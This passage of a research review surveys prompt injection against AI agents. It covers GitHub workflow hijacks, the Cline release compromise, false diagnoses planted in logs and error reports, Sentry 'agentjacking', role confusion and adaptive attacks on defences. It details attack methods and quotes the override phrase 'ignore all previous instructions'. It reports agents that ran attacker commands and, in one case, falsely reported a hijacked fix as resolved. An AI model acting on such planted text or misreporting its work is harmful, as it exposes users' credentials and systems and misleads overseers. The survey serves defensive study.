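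Several of these workflows had defences. Google's Gemini workflow labelled a stranger's comment as untrusted and let the agent run only a short list of commands. JAW disguised its text as a bug report that called for routine diagnostics, and used permitted commands to recover a key from the memory of a running program. Google fixed the flaw and paid a bounty. In a smaller comparison, JAW got past both the model's defences and the workflow's restrictions in all nine combinations of model and workflow, after an average of 2.3 to 6 attempts. AutoDAN-Turbo, an established technique for getting models to break their rules, succeeded in only two combinations, both on a workflow that lacked strong restrictions on the agent's actions.

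*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reported a much lower count. Its tool flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 agent workflows from 10,792 repositories, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable. The two studies used different samples, tools and definitions of an attack, so neither count is a good estimate for GitHub as a whole. Even by the lower count, strangers could steer a privileged agent in hundreds of projects.

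GitHub's own Agentic Workflows had a related weakness. Levi's *GitLost* describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Noma posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and got the agent, acting as a confused deputy, to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

### The Cline release

In early 2026, somebody used this kind of weakness against Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added a workflow that had Claude sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

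The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he explained how an attacker could use an issue to reach Cline's release credentials. The sorting workflow had few permissions and no publishing tokens, but it shared a build cache (files saved to speed up later jobs) with the workflow that published a new test version every night.

An attacker would put instructions in an issue's title for Claude to install a helper package. The package's installation script would run the attacker's program, which would fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub would then delete the older files to make room, and the program would replace them with tampered copies. When the nightly workflow next ran, it would load these copies and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. The tokens for nightly versions could also publish production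 releases, because the registries tied them to the publisher or the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both.

Khan tested the opening step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. In GitInject, by contrast, three other Claude models refused every attack that came through an issue. The goal of the planted text may explain the difference. GitInject's attacks were open requests for a token or a list of private repositories, while Khan's attack was a request for a routine installation, and Claude had no chance to inspect the script before it ran.

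Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) matches Khan's account of how the attack worked and the main dates. The entry for 28 January comes from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a reconstruction based on GitHub's public records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; later messages also fail to get it fixed |
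| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with a title modelled on Khan's tests |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests a tampered cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes a tampered version, 2.3.0, with a stolen token |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version |

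The tampered release came eight days after Cline removed the vulnerable workflow. Cline had tried to revoke its tokens on 9 February, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. The page its staff checked showed no active tokens. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had revoked everything, and it corrected this only after the attack.

The evidence linking the issue to the release is strong but incomplete. Bargury recovered the deleted issue, which pointed to a package set up to download and run a script, but he could not recover the script. He concluded with high confidence that the account's owner had found Khan's public test repository, copied the method and stolen the token. Cline attributes the release to "a third party" and doesn't name the issue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used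 this route.

The attack did limited harm. Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, estimated about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours. His company, StepSecurity, flagged the release within 14 minutes because someone had published it by hand and it lacked the usual proof of where it was built. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and its extensions for code editors were unaffected.

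Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because its background service has broad access to a machine and starts again whenever the machine restarts. But Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because the installation neither set up nor started that service. Plate's assessment fits better with what the release did. Bargury also thought the release looked more like a researcher's demonstration than a malicious campaign. However, the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware to everyone who installed the program that morning.

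Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents, stopped using the cache in publishing workflows and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. It now says the original set-up was equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

Attacks like this still seem to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found roughly one per 3.3 million items, which would be about 44 in its whole collection. The attacks it found did target the agents that maintainers use for sorting and review. The study counted only hidden text, so it would have missed a visible title like the one used against Cline.

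Attackers already post to GitHub in bulk to reach automated systems. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report that someone sent at least 83 posts with hidden commands to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The targets were ordinary workflows that paste a stranger's text into shell code, with no AI agent involved. Investigators found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

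## False explanations planted in logs and error reports

Attackers usually plant orders in tickets and GitHub issues, such as to post a token or install a package, but an outsider can also plant a false account of what has gone wrong. Suppose the nightly review includes a ticket in which an attacker claims that the payment page has failed ever since the last database update, and that going back to the previous version fixed the same fault at another company. The ticket contains no order and doesn't mention the agent. But if the agent's job includes fixing faults, it may, as part of its normal work, reinstall an old database version with a known security hole.

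### Evidence instead of orders

A false explanation can mislead an agent that separates instructions from data perfectly, just as it can mislead a human engineer. In the database ticket case, the company wanted the agent to read tickets as evidence about faults. The agent did so and kept to its task, but it believed a stranger's false explanation. David C gives the usual account of prompt injection, which is that a model mistakes data for instructions. That account fits a ticket that gets an agent to email out customer records, because the agent drops its own task for the attacker's, but it fits the database ticket badly.

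*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* makes part of the difference precise. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the data it can trust (such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to a message), U the untrusted data (such as the message itself) and A the attacker's text, which the attacker can only add to U. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if A were part of the instructions:

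model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In what the paper calls agent data injection, the model behaves as if A were trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The agent then carries on with the user's task, but uses facts that the attacker supplied. In one demonstration, researchers posted a GitHub comment that coding agents misread as coming from a project maintainer, which led Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to run malicious commands. Against the strongest defences tested, agent data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injections.

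The agent can accept the false diagnosis in the database ticket even when it correctly recognizes that a customer wrote it, since customers are often right about what broke. The agent still treats the diagnosis as untrusted data, but gives it too much weight.

Researchers classify such attacks differently. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) separates misinformation from indirect prompt injection and counts an agent acting on an unverified claim as misinformation. In *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, manipulation by instructions includes attacks that present a harmful action as a normal step in the work. Both choices are defensible because most planted explanations end by recommending a fix, which is close to an instruction.

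Some instructions in the material an agent reads are legitimate, such as those in runbooks. *RAISED* (2026) adds the example of a tool output that asks for a confirmation code. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, recommends treating the systems' records as data and isolating any instructions in them. That helps against planted commands, but a false explanation can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. The survey lists a plausible cause without traceable evidence as a separate kind of failure.

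### From a failed request to a false diagnosis

Companies have begun to use agents to look after their computer systems, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). The agent diagnoses faults from telemetry, the records that a system produces about itself. These include logs of individual events, metrics such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next. Some of the text in telemetry comes from outsiders, even though it looks internal. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed how an attacker with no privileged access or inside knowledge could use that text to choose the agent's diagnosis.

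The attack starts with requests that fail. Software usually logs a failed request with details that help engineers investigate it, such as the address the visitor asked for, the name of the visitor's browser or a username that doesn't exist. The visitor chooses all of these. The team's tool, AIOpsDoom, first explores the public site to find where it accepts input. It then asks for pages that don't exist and sends requests with the planted text in almost every field it can change, so the attacker doesn't need to know which fields the target logs. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests left the planted text in 29 telemetry entries.

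Older log-injection attacks often forge or truncate entries by abusing the log's format. Here, each entry accurately records a request that someone made, so it passes format checks.

In the main experiments, the agent started work when monitoring software raised an alert after more than 100 web requests failed within 60 seconds. The requests that plant the attacker's text also fail, so sending enough of them can trigger the alert. Some agents start from a ticket instead, which gives an attacker who can file one even more control over the timing and the reported symptoms.

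The planted text gives a false cause that matches the errors the attacker has just produced, and a fix that would make sense if that cause were true. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. Here, the attacker supplies the shortcut, and the agent takes it because it looks like a quick way to close the incident. In the 2025 version of the paper, they say that the agent reaches plausible but wrong conclusions while its overall goal stays intact.

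In one run on the social network, an agent using GPT-4o first checked network and memory metrics, which showed nothing useful to the attacker. At its fifth step, it read the web server's logs, where the planted text appeared as the name of a user someone had tried to follow. The agent concluded that an outdated server was causing the errors, and proposed adding the attacker's package source and upgrading from it. It also gave the server's exact version number, which was not in the planted text. This true detail would probably make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

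The team tested three harmful remedies:

- Adding a malicious package source, which lets the attacker supply software for the machine to install.
- Downgrading a service to a version with a known flaw, which the attacker can then exploit.
- Weakening the configuration, for example by switching internal health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.

Adding the package source leads most directly to code execution. Once the machine installs the attacker's package, the attacker's code runs there, often with the administrator rights that system-wide installations usually need. A downgrade requires a further attack to run code, and a weaker configuration may only expose traffic to eavesdropping.

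### What 180 trials found

Pasquini and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three demonstration applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs (ReAct and Flash), two models and the three remedies. They ran each combination five times, resetting the application on fresh machines before every run. The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials.

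| Part of the set-up | Option | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Remedy | Malicious package source | 88% |
| | Weaker configuration | 88% |
| | Downgrade | 93% |

The application affected the attack's success more than the agent's design did. The hotel site recorded outsiders' text only in traces, as part of a web address, where the encoding garbled it. The shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, so the agent sometimes never came across the planted text. The downgrade probably did best because engineers often roll back software after a fault.

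The failure analysis covers 20 unsuccessful runs, although the success rates imply 18. Its percentages convert to nine runs in which the planted text never reached the agent, seven in which the agent ignored the text or followed only part of it, and four in which the agent recognised an attack. The text reached the agent in roughly 170 runs, and the agent accepted the attacker's remedy in about 94% of them.

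Ordinary injection phrasings did far worse, failing in every run. The team took ten from public sources, including the demand to ignore all previous instructions, and attached the harmful fix to each. They tried each phrasing three times on the social network with GPT-4o and the ReAct agent, the easiest target in the main experiment. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of these runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

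The ten phrasings in this comparison were weak. Several had nothing to do with servers, such as a complaint about a late order and a request for a villain's monologue. The comparison shows that stock phrases fail in a log, but not that a well-written instruction in the style of an engineer's note would fail too.

The 90% figure is the share of runs in which the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, whether or not anything carried it out. Some operations agents pass their proposals to a second agent with a shell, so the attack leads directly to code execution, while others pass them to an engineer, who may reject them. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim. The team checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

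The applications had no faults of their own during the attacks, so the agents had no real fault to weigh against the attacker's false explanation. The agents also weren't especially good at diagnosis. In separate runs without an attacker, Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in only half of its attempts at 12 ordinary fault-finding tasks. The same pairing accepted the attacker's explanation 82% of the time. An agent better at diagnosis might check whether the server was really out of date before blaming the errors on that.

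The models tested are also old, dating from August 2024 and April 2025. The newer one was more resistant, but when the team ran it with Flash on a schedule, without any alert, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs. The paper's proposed defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text from outsiders in telemetry with neutral labels before the agent reads it.

### Later tests on logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is the closest to a replication on newer models. Shah planted 32 harmful fixes in cloud logs, build output and error reports, and gave each of eight models a shell and a command-line tool for managing Amazon's cloud. Shah ran each model on every fix five times, for 160 runs per model, and the test software intercepted commands before they could do damage. Shah wrote the text directly into the records rather than inserting it through failed requests, so LogJack tests only whether a model follows what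 it reads.

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Code-execution attacks that worked | Dangerous commands after harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 29 of 30 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 29 of 30 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 22 of 30 | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8 of 30 | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 15 of 30 | 4% |
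| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 5 of 30 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0 of 30 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0 of 30 | 0% |

Pasquini and colleagues' high success rate doesn't carry over to every model. The two Claude models never issued a planted command that would have run the attacker's code. The other six models did, four of them in at least half of their attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after reading harmless logs as after reading poisoned ones, so its 15.6% rate of dangerous commands probably reflects a general readiness to make changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none after harmless logs but did so in 19.4% of the poisoned runs. It never copied the planted command, but the attacker's text apparently led it to attempt risky repairs of its own. It flagged an injection in 71.9% of the poisoned runs, so noticing an attack did not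 always stop it from acting on the situation the attacker had described.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the planted text as suspicious and removed the part of the command that would have sent data to an outside address. It then ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system.

GPT-4o resisted one openly malicious entry in all five runs, but in all five it followed a disguised entry that cited a made-up company procedure. Devstral's output justified a planted change to access rights with the sentence "The resolution is documented in the logs". Many of Shah's entries combined false evidence (an error and its supposed cause) with a command to run. The results show that plausible operational advice works, but not how much of the effect came from the explanation and how much from the command.

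When Shah added one sentence to the agent's instructions, telling the models to report their findings and not carry out any fixes, the rate of copied commands fell to 1.9% or less for every model except Llama, where it was still 30%. An operator can use that instruction only if somebody else will make the repairs.

Attackers also have a reason to plant false explanations in security logs, because agents read those logs to judge whether an attack has taken place. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on logs of simulated attacks, with text planted in fields such as the web address or browser name. The model had no tools and only labelled entries, summarised them or advised on a response. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry harmless, but false claims of authority, written like notes from the security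 team, worked 68% of the time when the system had no defences.

Summaries were the most vulnerable output, and text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a final verdict spoiled 96% of undefended ones. The spoiled summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless outright, so a supervisor who searched only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them. The test used one small, old model and synthetic logs, and the rates may be much lower for current models. But an attacker in this setting needs no separate step to deliver the false explanation, because the request used for the break-in can also contain it.

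*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that defenders can accidentally make this worse with decoys, which are fake resources that a company sets up to expose intruders who touch them. If a decoy accepts written data, an intruder can write text there, knowing that a defender's agent will read it.

Some evidence also suggests that models reject planted text partly because it is unrelated to their task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with fixed goals to attacks whose goal resembled a correct answer. In an example of the second kind, an assistant writes a workshop announcement, and the planted text asks it to change the starting time from 10 to 11 a.m. When the attacker had three attempts at each language task, attacks with fixed goals succeeded on 3.2% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. The rate rose to 36.7% when the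 goal was a plausible but incorrect answer, and it increased for all seven models tested. These attacks still used instructions rather than false evidence alone, but they suggest that a model can pass the standard tests and remain easy to mislead about details.

### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes "agentjacking", an attack that used an error report to run code on developers' machines. The attack relies on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software so that developers can fix faults.

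A website that uses Sentry includes a credential called a DSN (Data Source Name) in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The DSN lets anyone submit errors but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Before AI agents began reading these reports, a stranger who abused the DSN could do little more than flood developers with false ones.

The attacker copies the DSN from the site and submits an invented error report to Sentry. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes how formatting in the report makes one section look just like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the false section as a diagnosis and runs the command it recommends. In Tenet's demonstration, the command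 downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled.

The agent acts with the developer's rights, so code it runs can reach the developer's cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. As in the ServiceNow study, an authorized user starts the agent, but the planted text comes from someone with no right to run it.

Agentjacking is only partly a case of false evidence, because the planted section also contains a command. But the developer has asked for a fix, and applying the one in an error report is a normal way to carry out that request. The forged layout also makes an outsider's words look like Sentry's, much as the forged GitHub comment made a stranger's words look like a maintainer's.

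Accounts of Tenet's work widely report a success rate of 85%, but they disagree about what was tested. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, attributes the rate to controlled tests against Claude Code. Infosecurity Magazine applies it to several popular agents, including Cursor and Codex, and The Hacker News applies it to tests against more than 100 organisations. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts. The figure is good evidence that the attack often works, but it can't be reliably compared with results from other studies.

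Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a valid DSN that would accept false errors. According to Callahan, Tenet found them through passive reconnaissance, and 71 of the organisations run sites among the million most popular. Sentry intends DSNs to be public, so finding one doesn't show whether the organisation uses an agent to read its errors, or whether that agent can run commands without approval.

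The remaining figure, more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors, is the most important because it counts agents that ran something. Tenet reports confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports more than 100 companies whose agents ran the test code, although several agents could belong to one company. Nobody can turn the number of agents into a rate without knowing how many false reports Tenet planted, or how many of them an agent read.

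Tenet Security has a commercial interest in these results. Its post concludes that only monitoring the agent at runtime can still catch the attack, and it sells a product that monitors running agents and blocks dangerous actions. It has also released free settings for Claude Code and Cursor that require a person to approve commands drawn from outside tools. Approval should stop the attack when the person reads the command. If it does, the post's claim that no security control detects the attack is too strong.

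Agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, but Shah's models mostly obeyed an instruction not to carry out fixes. These results are compatible because an agent can follow a ban on fixes without judging the log, whereas to ignore untrusted data it must first identify which data are untrusted, which the forged layout is meant to prevent.

### Sentry's reply and the wider pattern

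Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did switch on a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests, but an attacker who words the report differently would get past it.

Sentry has a point that forged error reports are hard to block on arrival. It has to accept errors from browsers it has never seen, and it can't tell from a browser's message alone whether a real crash produced it. Sentry has more control over how its MCP server presents the report. It could label the fields that outsiders fill in and stop their contents from imitating Sentry's own advice. These changes would make forgery harder, but an agent could still accept a plausible false explanation that was clearly labelled as outside input.

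Tenet then applied the method to other services and presented the results at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack through Cloudflare, which filters web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocks a malicious request but records it word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review a company's blocked requests, the agent treats the planted text as a real finding, redirects the company's web address to the attacker and reports the problem as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code on a set-up that Cloudflare recommends.

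Tenet also found more than 2,700 public keys for Datadog, a monitoring service, that let an outsider plant a false urgent alert. The accompanying claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable seems to be based on the share that use these products (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog), which is a measure of possible targets.

In this round, the Sentry attack also worked through Seer, Sentry's own AI for analysing errors. Seer read the false report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent then relied on Seer's analysis and ran the malicious code.

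## How well models and filters recognise planted instructions

Sentry answered Tenet's report with a filter that blocks a single string. Much better filters exist, and AI companies train their models to resist planted instructions. A company that relies on recognition alone to protect its ticket reviewer assumes that planted text differs detectably from honest data, that a filter or a trained model can learn the difference, and that the remaining error is small enough to accept. These assumptions hold fairly well against careless attackers, but all three are weaker against a patient attacker, who can rewrite a ticket until something gets through.

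### Classifiers and instruction training

An injection classifier is a separate program that reads a text and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. The operator sets a threshold, and the software blocks or holds back anything that scores above it. Many classifiers are small language models that developers have fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. *PVDetector* (2026) lists some alternatives. A known-answer check gives a model the record along with a simple task, such as repeating a secret key, and flags the record if the model fails. Other methods need no training and look for side effects of an attack, such as output that changes sharply after a small change to the input.

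Model makers can also build the recognition into the agent's own model. In training for instruction priority, the model earns a reward for obeying the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict, and tool output ranks lowest. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a very large version of this training at OpenAI, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by playing against each other:

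1. The software starts a defender on an ordinary task and pauses it at a tool response, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker edits that response. It can try out drafts on the defender and study the results.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out.
4. The defender resumes its task. It earns a reward for ignoring the planted text and finishing the job, while the attacker earns one for hijacking it.
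5. The training process updates both models, and the game repeats.

Early in training, the attacker, GPT-Red, wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to forge text that resembled the defender's own reasoning. OpenAI used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

### Whether planted text looks different

Attackers can plant instructions in a ticket queue without using a conspicuous order such as "ignore all previous instructions". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined texts that got past injection detectors and found that many were not obviously harmful. One resembled a company notice saying that anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain temporary file. A detector strict enough to catch it would also flag many genuine notices.

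Planted instructions are even harder to recognise in support tickets, because honest tickets contain many requests. Fei and colleagues' bound also limits any classifier that sees only a ticket's text, since an attacker can copy the wording of honest tickets so that planted text doesn't differ detectably from them.

### Role confusion

A model may fail to treat planted text as coming from a stranger, even when the text is plainly out of place. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trace this to how models represent the source of a text. The harness puts markers around each part of the prompt to show its role, such as user message or tool output. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the role largely from a passage's style, and usually go by the style when it conflicts with the marker.

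To measure this, they built "role probes". They wrapped each of a set of neutral web passages in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which role's markers surrounded the passage. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

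The team next ran the probes in four open models on real user messages wrapped as tool output. The probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that these messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output. This suggests that the markers did not control how the models internally classified the text.

In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a secret file. The command stayed the same, but the team varied the text around it using 212 templates, some of which simply stated that the user had written what followed. Before the model generated any of its reply, the probes measured how strongly the command registered as user text. The attack worked 2% of the time where that measure was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

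Forged reasoning worked in a similar way. Ordinary injections against an agent with a shell succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the tested models. When the team added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In separate chat tests, the team rewrote the forgeries to keep their arguments but remove the characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not weighing the arguments.

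Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an attack. It may recognise that the text came from a tool, which would protect it whatever the wording, or it may have memorised what attacks look like, which protects it only against familiar ones. They conclude that current models mostly memorise. The probes support this for the models tested, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, but larger models could differ. Wallace and colleagues independently discovered forged reasoning and trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resists such attacks better than its predecessors, but this could be because it has learned to track the source of a text or because it has memorised another kind of attack.

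Role confusion helps explain why a ticket worded like an engineer's note is more dangerous than a blunt command. It explains less about why false diagnoses work, because they can mislead an agent even when it has correctly identified the author as a customer.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Developers have usually tested defences on fixed sets of known attacks, but real attackers can study a defence and change their text to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried this on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model.

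In each of the team's automated attacks, a program proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the promising ones, then repeated the process.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on simulated attacks | 100% |
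| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on simulated attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The change within each row is more informative. For example, attacks on Meta-SecAlign had succeeded only 2% of the time on the standard benchmark. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of cases attempted by both, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

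These attackers had advantages that a stranger filing tickets would lack. The search program used against the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. But three of the four classifiers were not proprietary, so an attacker who knew which one a company used could test attacks on a private copy.

*AutoDojo* (2026) later found the same weakness with less effort, using only a few queries to rewrite attacks and testing ten defences. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Some defences held up, especially those that restrict the system around the model instead of judging the text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that defences that restrict actions also need adaptive tests.

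### Where resistance stood in late 2026

The models in those experiments are old, and the best newer ones are much harder to hijack. Anthropic recorded no successful attack when it tested Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

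The Mythos card also reports that, in a general audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Planted tickets often contain such claims, though the audit wasn't an injection test.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether good scores like these mean that the problem is solved. They note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks that people had written earlier for a public competition. They then built 100 new scenarios in which the attack's goal is harmless. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make it record a blood pressure reading. To pass this test, a model has to recognise that nobody with authority asked for the action,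 because the action itself isn't dangerous.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could query the target 320 times per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target, also ran the swarm, it withstood 87% of scenarios through the first 150 queries and 66% through all 320. Against swarms run by weaker models, it withstood at least 96% of scenarios through 150 queries.

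*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker whose position was closer to that of someone filing tickets. The attacking program first tested attacks on its own copy of the agent, where it could see what worked, and then attacked without live feedback. It tied each harmful step to the user's task. In one example, an agent refused to run a script that deleted files, but ran it after the researchers planted a false error in an application log and described the script in a project file as the necessary repair.

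| Target | Attack | Chance to adapt and retry | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Human attacks from a 2025 competition | None; replayed as written | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red in similar scenarios | Yes, with feedback | Under 4%, averaged over attempts | Wallace and colleagues |
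| Gemini 4 Argon | Agent swarm | Yes, 150 queries | 13% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Agent swarm | Yes, 320 queries | 34% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Agent swarm | Yes, 150 queries | 95% to 99% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| OpenClaw-based agents, five models | Conartist, 576 tool-use cases | In rehearsal only | 32% | Rong and colleagues |
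| Computer-using agents | Conartist, Reddit tasks | In rehearsal only | 67% | Rong and colleagues |

Before GPT-5.6 recorded its low rate, OpenAI had trained it on attacks from the same program that tested it. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the strongest attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training and on whole kinds of task that it had also kept out, including coding agents. OpenAI chose those attacks for their strength, so ordinary attacks would succeed less often.

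Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model for the main tests. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. Without them, an attacker succeeded against the same model in 97 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries. The scenarios, query limits and attackers all differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the outer defences.

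Protection depends heavily on the choice of model. A company that runs its ticket reviewer on an open-weight model, perhaps to keep customer data in house, may have far less protection than the headline figures indicate. Most blunt attacks on the strongest models now fail, but a persistent attacker who also has a capable model still succeeds in a minority of cases.

### A hundred tickets

Whether a small failure rate is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try. If each planted record succeeds with probability p, and n tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is

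1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each planted record independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that cuts the rate per record to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by filing 1,000 tickets, which may take an afternoon with a short script if the form is public.

The true chance may be lower, because attempts against one target are seldom independent. Suppose one company in a hundred runs an agent that always follows the instructions in a particular text, and the other 99 run agents that never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending 100 copies to a randomly chosen company also works only 1% of the time. More generally, if attempts against each target are independent but targets differ in p, the average chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

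Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how large this effect can be. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 95% by the 16th attempt. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

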